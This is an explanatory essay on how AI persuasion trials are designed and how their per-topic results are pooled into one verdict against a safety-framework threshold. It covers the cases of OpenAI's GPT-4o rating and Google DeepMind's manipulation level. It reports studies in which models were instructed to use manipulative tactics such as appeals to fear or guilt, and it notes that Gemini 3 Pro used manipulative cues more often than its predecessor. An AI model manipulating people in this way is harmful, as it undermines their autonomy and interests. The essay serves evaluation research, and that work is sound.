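# Combining many small persuasion trials into one verdict on a dangerous AI capability

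## What a persuasion trial measures and why one topic is not enough

A persuasion trial is an experiment that measures how much an artificial intelligence (AI) model can change what people believe or do. Researchers randomly assign some participants to talk with a model instructed to persuade them to adopt a position, while the others have no such conversation. The difference between the two groups afterwards estimates the model's persuasive power on that topic. A topic is a single issue, claim or decision, such as a policy or an investment choice. AI developers and government institutes run these trials because a model that reliably shifts opinion could help a fraudster or a foreign influence campaign as easily as a charity.

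Several developers publish a safety framework, a document that commits them to extra safeguards once a model's capabilities reach a stated level, called the risk threshold. To apply the framework, a developer needs a single yes-or-no answer on whether each model has crossed the threshold. Trials instead produce a separate estimate for each topic, and these estimates contain random error and differ from one another. Combining them into one answer requires both statistics and a decision about what the threshold was for.

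The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that studies advanced AI models. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that AISI's Human Influence team ran dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in two years. Among other things, the team found that AI systems can outdo human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

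### One trial from start to finish

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) describe a good example of a trial procedure in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited UK adults through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. Each recruit passed a short writing test, gave some personal details and received one political issue at random. The recruit then rated three statements about that issue from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a text box.

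Participants were then randomly assigned to a treatment or control group. Those in the treatment group chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a fixed position. They could stop after two turns and had to stop after ten, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again.

Researchers differ over what the control group should do while the other participants are being persuaded. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the neutral topics were fluoride, recycling, antibiotics and artificial sweeteners. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*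 (2026) showed its control group an unrelated video or, on one of its two issues, sometimes a blank page. Unlike a blank page, a neutral chat controls for the effect of merely talking to a chatbot for ten minutes.

A trial needs a control condition because people's ratings can change without the model. Suppose, in an invented example, that both groups start with an average rating of 48, and afterwards the treatment group averages 56 and the control group 51. The control group rose 3 points without the model, perhaps because people had thought about the question in between or because of the week's news. The model's effect is the difference between the two final averages, 56 minus 51, so it accounts for 5 of the treatment group's 8-point rise.

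Random assignment justifies attributing those 5 points to the model. If people chose whether to talk to the model, those who did might be more curious or more open to argument than the rest. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by chance, even in traits that nobody measured, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, an AISI researcher called randomised trials "the gold standard" for this work.

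Dropouts can bias a randomised comparison, because the people who leave one group may differ from those who leave the other. In the four studies by Hackenburg and colleagues that compared AI with human persuaders, between 3.5 and 5.0 per cent of participants left before the final measurement, and in two of the studies the rate differed between conditions. When the researchers recalculated the AI's lead over the humans under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people, it shrank but stayed above zero.

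Even a clean trial measures only participants' opinions within minutes of a conversation they agreed to have for money. Some of the change fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their 2025 experiments after a month, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

How people encounter the persuasion probably matters more. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions. One group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up in ordinary use. A second had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. That conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (SD, the usual measure of how widely scores spread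 around their average), while eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved them by 0.034. On a scale with an SD of 25 points, the conversation's effect is 9 points and the stealth chatbot's is less than 1.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason not to read a trial's effect as a forecast of election results. It is a weaker objection to using the effect as a measure of capability, which is what a risk threshold usually concerns, because the trial estimates what the model can do once someone is listening. A framework that covers real-world harm also needs an estimate of how often people listen, which has to come from other evidence.

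### Reading one result

Take the effect of 5 points again and suppose that the trial had 139 people in each group. Another 278 people would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error in an estimated effect. For two groups of equal size it is

standard error = SD × √(2/n)

where SD is the standard deviation of individual ratings and n is the number of people in each group. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain: each has a chance variance of SD²/n, and the variance of their difference is the sum of the two. With an SD of 25 the standard error is 25 × √(2/139), which is 3 points.

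The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many. An analyst can also reduce it without recruiting anyone else, by using the rating each person gave before the conversation. People who start high tend to finish high, so the analyst can subtract the part of the final rating that the first one predicts. If the two ratings correlate at 0.8, this cuts the standard error by 40 per cent. Hackenburg and his co-authors make an adjustment of this kind in their 2025 and 2026 work. The invented trials leave it out to keep the arithmetic short.

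A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For an estimated effect of 5 with a standard error of 3, it runs from −0.9 to 10.9. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval this way each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect.

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero, in either direction, if the true effect were zero. Here the estimate is 1.67 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.10. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not.

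This non-significant result does not show that the model is harmless on this topic, because the interval reaches almost 11 points and the data are compatible with a large effect as well as with none. In a real trial, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) held the AI to the message length and typing speed of a human debater. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it was 0.0 points, with a p-value of 0.96 and an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. That trial was large enough to make a gap of even 2 points implausible. Both results are "not significant", but only the narrow interval is evidence that a difference is small. The interval is therefore more useful than the p-value for a safety verdict, especially because the usual p-value compares the effect with zero, not with the threshold.

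Some outcomes are yes or no, such as whether a person signs a petition. Researchers can report these as a difference in percentage points or as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of people who sign divided by the number who do not. If 20 of 100 people sign in the control group, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25; if 30 of 100 sign after talking to the model, they are 30/70, or 0.43. The odds ratio is 0.43 divided by 0.25, about 1.7, and a value of 1 would mean no difference. Signatures rose by 50 per cent in this example, or 10 percentage points, but an odds ratio of 1.7 is easy to misread as a 70 per cent increase. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used differences in percentage points in the main analysis of its petition experiments and, as a check, repeated the analysis with logistic regression, the method behind most published odds ratios.

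### Why evaluators use many topics, and why each trial is then small

An evaluator who put every participant on one topic would get a precise estimate of the model's effect on that topic only. This is not enough for a framework, which is used to judge the model as a whole, because there is good reason to think that a model's effect depends on what it is arguing for.

The 2026 contests between AI and human persuaders covered ten UK policy questions, including the return of museum objects and the pension age. The AI's lead over the humans was 3.0 points on one question and 9.6 on another. Some of that range must be chance error, and some may be because the humans argued certain cases better than others. A further result from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that part of the range is real. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people whose starting agreement was fairly low (at the 25th percentile)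 and only 3.7 among people who already leaned towards the position (at the 75th). Topics differ in how many people start out in agreement, so the effect probably differs between topics too.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) provides similar evidence in its summary of a 2025 meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Results varied widely, mostly depending on the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The meta-analysis included only seven studies, which is little evidence for separating the effects of three factors. Still, no study of several topics seems to have found the same effect for all of them.

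So evaluators spread their participants across many topics, which raises the standard error for each one. In the second and third of their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 47,417 people and 697 positions on political issues, or about 68 people per position. Even with an equal split between treatment and control, and an SD of 25, a trial of that size has a standard error of about 6 points. That is too imprecise to say much about any single position, and the researchers did not try to, because they wanted results that held across a wide range of issues. The 2026 contests had fewer topics and aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each class of human persuader, or roughly 100 per topic.

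More money would help, up to a point. To get a standard error of 1 point on each of ten topics, assuming an SD of 25, an evaluator would need 1,250 people per group, or 25,000 in all, for one version of one model. This is nearly a third of the number of people AISI's team reports for two years of work.

### Ten topics and a threshold

The following data set and its threshold are invented. An evaluator tested one model on ten topics, with 139 people in the treatment group and 139 in the control group for each topic. No one took part in more than one trial, so the total is 2,780 people. The standard deviation is 25 points on every topic, so every standard error is 3 points.

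| Topic | Estimated effect (points) | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −4.9 to 6.9 | 0.74 |
| B | 2 | −3.9 to 7.9 | 0.50 |
| C | 3 | −2.9 to 8.9 | 0.32 |
| D | 3 | −2.9 to 8.9 | 0.32 |
| E | 4 | −1.9 to 9.9 | 0.18 |
| F | 5 | −0.9 to 10.9 | 0.10 |
| G | 5 | −0.9 to 10.9 | 0.10 |
| H | 6 | 0.1 to 11.9 | 0.046 |
| I | 8 | 2.1 to 13.9 | 0.008 |
| J | 13 | 7.1 to 18.9 | below 0.001 |

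The risk threshold in this example is 10 points, a round number that makes the comparisons easy to follow. It does not come from any developer's framework.

The ten effects have a mean of 5 points, half the threshold, but the largest effect, 13 points on topic J, is above it. Two people will therefore reach opposite verdicts on the model if one looks at the mean and the other at topic J.

The intervals also do not settle whether this model has crossed the 10-point threshold. Topic J's interval begins at 7.1, so its true effect could be under 10. The intervals for F, G, H and I all extend past 10, so any one of those topics could have a true effect over the threshold that its small trial was too imprecise to detect. Using the same 2,780 people to test a single topic would have reduced the standard error to about 0.95 points, but left the other nine topics unexamined.

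## How developers have reached verdicts so far

By 2024, OpenAI was rating its models' persuasive power on a formal risk scale. It later removed persuasion from its safety framework, and a few months after that, in 2025, Google added persuasion to its own. Both companies have published verdicts, but neither has explained how it combined results on separate topics into one.

### OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o

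In 2024 OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical on each risk, and the highest of the four ratings was the model's overall rating. OpenAI would release a model only if its overall rating after safeguards was medium or lower.

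OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the model's safety report, rated persuasion as medium risk and the other three risks as low. The persuasion rating alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results, described the rating as "borderline medium". It did not delay the model's release.

OpenAI based the rating on tests of written persuasion. GPT-4o wrote articles and held chats on a few political topics, and OpenAI compared their effect on people's opinions with that of articles by professional writers. Overall, the AI was no more persuasive than the human writing, but it "exceeded the human interventions in three instances out of twelve". OpenAI said it had applied "pre-registered thresholds", meaning it had fixed them before seeing the results. It did not publish the thresholds or define "exceeded".

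That word could mean that GPT-4o's advantage was statistically significant in three instances. Suppose that the AI and the human writers were in fact equally persuasive every time, and that each of the twelve tests had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the AI. On average there would be 0.6 false wins. To find the chance of three or more, subtract the chances of none, one and two from 1:

1 − 0.95¹² − 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ − 66 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.02

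The 66 is the number of ways to pick two tests out of twelve. With a stricter test, which wrongly favours the AI 2.5 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Under this reading, luck is a poor explanation for the three wins, and GPT-4o probably beat the human articles in at least one instance. Since it had no advantage overall, its performance must also have varied considerably between instances.

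"Exceeded" could also mean only that GPT-4o had the larger estimate, however small the gap. If the two sides were equally persuasive, GPT-4o would then have the larger estimate in about six of the twelve comparisons on average, and in three or fewer about 7 per cent of the time. Having it in only three would therefore be weak evidence that GPT-4o was less persuasive, which is not a good reason to raise its risk rating.

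Both calculations treat the twelve instances as independent, but they probably were not. OpenAI's chart covers abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, with a liberal and a conservative half for each topic and three bars in each half. The bars most likely show the human article, the GPT-4o article and the GPT-4o chatbot. That would give twelve comparisons between AI and human, but they would cover only three topics and use each of six human results twice. If one human article did badly by chance, both the GPT-4o article and the chatbot would look more persuasive by comparison.

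| Meaning of "exceeded" | Result | Chance if all twelve are independent | Chance if pairs share a human article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, one-sided 5% test | Three or more wins | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| Significant, one-sided 2.5% test | Three or more wins | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Larger estimate only | Three or fewer wins | 7.3% | 10.7% |

All the probabilities in the table assume that the AI and the human writers were equally persuasive. The last column also assumes equal group sizes and different participants for each of the six human articles. Sharing the human articles weakens the evidence under either reading, but does not reverse it.

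OpenAI mentioned no significance test, so the system card does not show which reading is right. The rating makes more sense if the three wins were the statistically significant ones, because a company would be unlikely to treat three wins as a warning sign if the model had lost the other nine comparisons.

The three wins may not have affected GPT-4o's rating. OpenAI again rated persuasion medium in the system card for a later model, o1. It said that o1's arguments were about as persuasive as human-written text on the same topics, but that o1 did not outperform top human writers or reach the high threshold. If matching ordinary human writing was enough for a medium rating, GPT-4o could have earned one on its overall result. OpenAI's published evidence is equally consistent with a rule based on the average and one based on the number of wins.

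The tests of GPT-4o's voice were easier to interpret. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race and measured changes in their hypothetical party preferences. The model's audio clips had an effect of 6.08 per cent, compared with 7.82 per cent for clips recorded by humans. Its conversations had an effect of 5.74 per cent, compared with 8.85 per cent for conversations with a person. A week later, the effect was 0.82 per cent for the model's conversations and −0.72 per cent for its clips. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk from voice as low. Humans did better in both formats, so judging by the average or by the worst case would have led to the same verdict, whereas that choice could have changed the verdict on the written results.

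Samadi's *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* uses GPT-4o's persuasion rating as its main example of mixed findings gathered under one label. Samadi argues that readers should be able to inspect what a developer compared the model with and what rule it used to set the threshold. OpenAI disclosed the comparison but not the rule.

If the rule was to count wins, publishing it would have exposed two weaknesses, both of which appear in the invented data set of ten topics. Three of the topics, H, I and J, have effects significantly different from zero, so the count is three out of ten. This count gives H and J equal weight, although the estimate is 6 points for H and 13 for J, and only J's is above the threshold of 10.

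The count also depends on how many people take part. Suppose the evaluator had recruited four times as many people and got the same ten estimates. Each standard error would halve to 1.5 points, and every effect of 3 points or more would become significant. The count would rise from three to eight, even though the model was no more persuasive. A developer using such a rule could lower its model's apparent risk by running smaller trials.

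### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI stopped issuing persuasion ratings under its framework in 2025. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, tracks three areas of capability, and persuasion is not one of them. In the announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI also created a list of research categories for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet qualify for tracking, and it did not name persuasion there either.

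OpenAI's reason was that the framework deals with specifically defined severe harms and that persuasion did not meet the criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, found this "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but he did not accept that this excuses the developer. He also quoted the framework's first version, which defined critical persuasion risk as content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that goes against their own interest.

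The two positions are partly about different levels of capability. A model that met the old critical definition could cause severe harm by any reasonable standard, so Mowshowitz has a good case for keeping a threshold somewhere. Researchers have so far measured much smaller effects, typically a few points on a 100-point scale, and these fade. OpenAI's position is easier to defend for models with effects like these. But a framework is supposed to cover future models too, and dropping the category also removed the occasion for checking whether persuasion was approaching the critical level.

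Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, was more neutral. He told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its existing rules on model development and use. He added that AI's persuasive power in politics was "still a contested issue".

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, no persuasion result can by itself put a model over a threshold. OpenAI's limits on campaigning apply to users however persuasive the model is, so the company can enforce them without running a trial.

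### Google's level for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, the thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The third version, published on 22 September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably be expected to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A footnote explains that "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

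An evaluator has to interpret several terms in this definition before testing a model against it. "Substantially" concerns the size of the effect, but Google gives no threshold in points or as an odds ratio. "Systematically" suggests that the model must succeed repeatedly, so it would be hard to justify a verdict based on a lucky result on one topic. It could mean success on most topics, or reliable success with most people in a single area such as personal finance. The phrase "identified high stakes contexts" fits the narrower interpretation, because a model that was dangerous only in finance would still be dangerous in an identified context. The definition also requires changes in both beliefs and behaviour, so a shift in opinion ratings alone would not be enough.

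The definition refers to expected harm, which a persuasion trial cannot measure because it depends on how many people a malicious user could reach and what those people would then do. To connect trial results to expected harm, Google models threats, which means working out in advance how misuse could lead to severe harm and which capabilities that misuse would need.

The next version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), numbered 3.1 and dated 17 April, kept the definition word for word. It raised the recommended security for a model that reaches the manipulation level, adding protection against theft by insiders and by well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. It also introduced a lower tier of thresholds for significant but not severe harm. That tier covers CBRN threats and the risks of AI research and misalignment, but not manipulation. In both versions, Google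 calls the manipulation level exploratory and warns that it may change the level substantially.

Google also sets an alert threshold for each critical level, to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. In version 3.0, Google tied these thresholds to particular evaluations. Version 3.1 also allows them to be based on expert judgement and other information, and describes them as "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response.

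Version 3.1 allows Google to change the alert threshold after a model crosses it, if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the original threshold was badly placed, as early guesses often are. But a threshold that moves after a model has crossed it is a weak constraint, and outsiders cannot tell how far it has moved if they never saw the original number.

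Besides the alert threshold, which allows for future progress, Google DeepMind uses a safety margin to allow for uncertainty about the present. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the margin covers the limits of its evaluations and threat modelling. If the evidence cannot rule out that a model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL), Google classes the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly.

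This rightly puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model has not crossed the line. A small, noisy trial should make a model harder to clear, because it can't rule out large effects. If developers instead cleared a model unless the evidence proved it had crossed the line, a small trial would make it easier to clear.

Google has made this kind of judgement about CBRN threats. At first it could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the critical level, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not.

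Google's wording allows an evaluator either to require every topic to pass or to test only the average, and the choice could change the verdict on the invented data. Suppose a topic passes, ruling out the 10-point threshold, if the upper end of its 95 per cent interval is below 10. Topics A to E pass, though E's interval ends at 9.9, and topics F to J fail. If every topic has to pass, the verdict is "cannot rule out". If only the average matters, the evaluator needs an interval around the average of 5 points. That interval is narrower than any single topic's because it combines all ten, so the model could be cleared.

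### The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

Google applied the manipulation level to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It recruited 610 participants in the UK through Prolific for its study. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against a stance on the topic.

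Participants rated their opinions before and after. Google also recorded whether they were willing to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition, and compared the chatbot with the flashcards using odds ratios.

On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both differed significantly from the flashcards. The two models did not differ significantly from each other. Google DeepMind said the results "did not near alert thresholds" and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

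Only the remark about alert thresholds bears directly on that verdict. The comparison with flashcards shows that the chatbot had some persuasive power of its own. The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns progress between models, and a non-significant difference would not prove that there was no progress. To judge the verdict, a reader would need to know the alert threshold, the topics, and how Google combined results across them. The report gives no number for the threshold and no pooling rule.

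A rough calculation shows how precise a study of this size could be. The standard error of an odds ratio is simplest on a logarithmic scale, where it is the square root of the sum of 1 divided by each of four counts: the people who acted and the people who did not, in each group. Suppose that all 421 people in the chatbot group talked to the same model, and that half of each group signed the petition. The standard error is then

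√(4/421 + 4/189) ≈ 0.175

An estimated odds ratio of 1 would have a 95 per cent interval from about 0.7 to 1.4. If half the flashcard group signed, an odds ratio of 1.4 would mean about 58 per cent of the chatbot group did. The study could therefore rule out a very large advantage over flashcards, but not one of a few percentage points. Dividing the participants among several topics would make the interval for each topic much wider. The study was probably big enough if the alert threshold were an odds ratio of 3, but probably too small if it were 1.3.

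Google also measured how often the models tried to manipulate people. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when asked only to help the user decide. Google saw no evidence that this made it more effective. Google relied mainly on the study of effects because the critical level concerns what someone could achieve by misusing a model. This is the right priority for a capability threshold, although more frequent attempts at manipulation may matter for ordinary users.

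For a third kind of evidence, outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found few overtly harmful responses. This test measures what the model will write, but it cannot show whether anyone would believe it.

The same report's cybersecurity verdict is much easier to follow, because the reader can see what triggered the alert and what evidence Google used to resolve it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. Google then looked at preliminary results from a newer, more realistic set of 13 challenges. The model had completed none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

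Persuasion is harder to report in this way because a persuasion trial gives an estimate with a margin of error, while a hacking challenge has a definite solution. This is a reason to publish more of the calculation. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) published a study of manipulation with 10,101 participants, and said it had based its tests of Gemini 3 Pro and other models on the same kind of evaluation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of those pages assess the model against the critical level, and shorter parts cover threat models, independent testing, and elicitation, which means getting the model to perform at its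 best in a test.

### The European code and other frameworks

European regulation gives developers another reason to test for manipulation. Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside CBRN threats, cyber offence and loss of control. The code calls for companies to define their own measurable risk tiers, decide which risks are acceptable, and include a safety margin, rather than setting a limit on persuasion itself.

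Some developers' documents now use the same four headings. For example, a November 2025 Safety and Security Framework on the website of METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists them as its primary risk categories. It also promises a method for deciding when a risk is unacceptable.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes manipulation in its assessment of dangerous capabilities, alongside CBRN threats and cybersecurity. Chinese researchers assess persuasion and manipulation as one of seven frontier risks, which also include cyber offence, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

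OpenAI's and Google's verdicts are not comparable, even though both companies use the same name for the risk, because they used different baselines. OpenAI compared GPT-4o with professional writers, and Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with flashcards. The same model could pass one test and fail the other, even if both companies set the same numerical threshold.

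## Deciding what to estimate: topics, comparison group and scale

The mismatch between OpenAI's baseline and Google's is one case of a wider problem. Before averaging a set of trials, evaluators must decide which topics to include, what to compare the model with, and which change in people to measure. Two competent teams can make different choices, test the same model, and publish averages that are barely comparable.

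### A fixed list or a sample of topics

The ten topics in a set of trials may be the only ones of interest, or they may be a sample from a larger set. If a country is about to vote on ten ballot measures and an evaluator wants to know how far a model could sway voters on them, the average effect over those ten is the quantity of interest. It is uncertain only because each trial had a limited number of participants. But if the topics are examples of all the policies that a foreign campaign might promote, another evaluator would have picked a different ten and could have got a different average, even with millions of participants.

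In the invented data set, all ten topics average 5 points, but the nine without topic J average 4.1. If the list is fixed, J belongs on it and 5 is the right figure. If the list is a sample, topics like J may make up a tenth of the population or a fiftieth, and the next sample could contain two of them or none. The margin of error then has to cover chance variation in which topics were sampled as well as the noise within each trial.

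Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, propose that researchers define a population of topics, draw some at random, run the same experiment on each and average the results. The proposal came from political science, where researchers often state a general theory and then test it on one issue. Defining the population is harder for evaluators of AI persuasion, because nobody has a list of everything a manipulator might want people to believe.

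Hackenburg and colleagues came fairly close in the larger of their 2025 experiments. They collected 611 topics from the website of the polling company YouGov and had GPT-4o discard those that were irrelevant to current UK politics, too specific to the UK, or about individual people, leaving 384. They added 360 positions written by GPT-4o, four on each of six sub-topics in 15 policy areas, and then removed unclear, awkward, irrelevant or inappropriate ones by hand, leaving 697.

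Because the topic set excludes individuals, its average cannot show how well a model attacks a political candidate. The topics excluded as "inappropriate" may also include some of those most important to a safety framework. For an earlier experiment, the team hand-picked ten positions with moderate public support so that ratings had room to move. This choice probably raised the average effect.

In some trials, the persuaders or the participants choose the topics. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a revised account of the contests between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let the human debaters vote for the ten policy positions they expected to argue best. This helped the humans, so the AI's lead on a randomly chosen policy may well be larger. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine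 and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Theories that more participants named therefore count for more in the average. Results also differed a good deal between theories. The estimated gap in belief change between people argued towards a theory and people argued away from it was 38.7 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, and 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51.

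A fixed list of topics suits a framework that addresses identified contexts, as Google's does, but the verdict then covers only those contexts. For example, a developer who has tested a model on ten policy questions has not shown that it is safe with respect to investment fraud.

### What to compare the model with

The 2026 contests compared AI with several groups of people and with a neutral chat, all on the same 0 to 100 scale.

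| Comparison group | AI's advantage (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat, no persuasion | about 13 to 14 | |
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

In this table, the AI's estimated effect is above the invented threshold of 10 points when the comparison is a neutral chat, but below it when the comparison is any of the human groups. Even the upper ends of the intervals for the human comparisons are below 10. More data would not reconcile the two verdicts, because they concern different quantities.

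The estimate also changes if the control group reads static text. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41 per cent) more persuasive than a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. The conversation's effect compared with no persuasion at all was therefore around 10 points. An evaluator who used the message as the control would have reported less than a third of that.

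The right baseline depends on what a malicious user would do without the model. A government running an influence campaign can hire skilled people, so a human comparison is relevant. A lone fraudster cannot pay the £140 an hour that the researchers paid canvassers, and without the model might send a form letter or do nothing. A human baseline also leaves out quantity. A model that equals a good canvasser would score zero against that baseline, even if it could hold thousands of conversations at once and so add a great deal to what an attacker can do.

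A control group without persuasion is therefore the better default for a capability threshold, with human comparisons reported beside it. It is also more stable than a human comparison, since the figures for human groups in the table range from 4.1 to 8.2 depending on whom the researchers recruited and how they trained them.

Developers can also compare a new model with its predecessor. This is useful for tracking progress but risky as a basis for clearing the new model. If each of four releases is 3 points more persuasive than the one before, the total gain is 12 points, though no single comparison exceeds 3. Small studies add to the risk because they can fail to detect a real increase. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, point out that in Google's own results the average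 odds of a belief change roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3, but the difference was not significant. They think the most likely explanation is that the newer model really is more persuasive, which is a fair best guess.

The control has to be the same on every topic. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* showed some participants a video of a human advocate on immigration but not on the minimum wage, so we can't calculate the models' average advantage over humans across both issues. The video also lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, so comparing it with a chatbot conversation would mix the effect of the speaker with the effect of the format.

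### How a control group can create differences between topics

Controls that look similar on paper may work differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people, and its tables show this.

The study consisted of nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). In the policy experiments, participants considered one of three national issues, such as high-speed rail in the UK. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation.

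Everyone first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** a chat with a model told to push one side and to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.
- **Non-explicit steering:** a chat with a model given the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and told not to deceive or invent misinformation.
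- **Control:** a set of cards to turn over, with arguments selected to favour one side.

The researchers measured four outcomes. A person who began neutral or on the model's side counted as having a *strengthened* belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. A person who began on the other side counted as having a *flipped* belief if they crossed the midpoint. The other two outcomes were behavioural: a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and a decision that put part of the participant's bonus payment at stake. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

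Here are the results for strengthened belief, calculated from the study's counts. The last two columns compare explicit steering with the cards.

| Domain | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards | Difference (percentage points) | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 56% | 55% | 47% | 9 | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Finance | 49% | 42% | 17% | 32 | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
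| Health | 59% | 50% | 58% | 1 | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |

Most of the variation in the odds ratios comes from the cards. The share of people who strengthened their belief ranges from 17 to 58 per cent with the cards, but only from 49 to 59 per cent with the model under explicit steering. The odds ratios suggest that the model was very persuasive on finance and ineffective on health, yet people who talked to it were slightly less likely to strengthen their belief in finance than in either of the other domains. If the finance cards had worked as well as the policy cards, with the same chat results, the finance odds ratio would have been 1.09.

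Akbulut and colleagues consider this possibility. They found the health cards unusually effective and suggest that participants may have preferred their format. The health cards looked like reviews from focus groups, while the finance cards looked like analysts' opinions and the policy cards like summaries of search results. The researchers also offer explanations that concern the model. A conversation may have helped people with the technical details of investing. On health, the model's safety training may have made it stick rigidly to its instructions, and participants rated it as more repetitive, less engaging and less knowledgeable on that topic.

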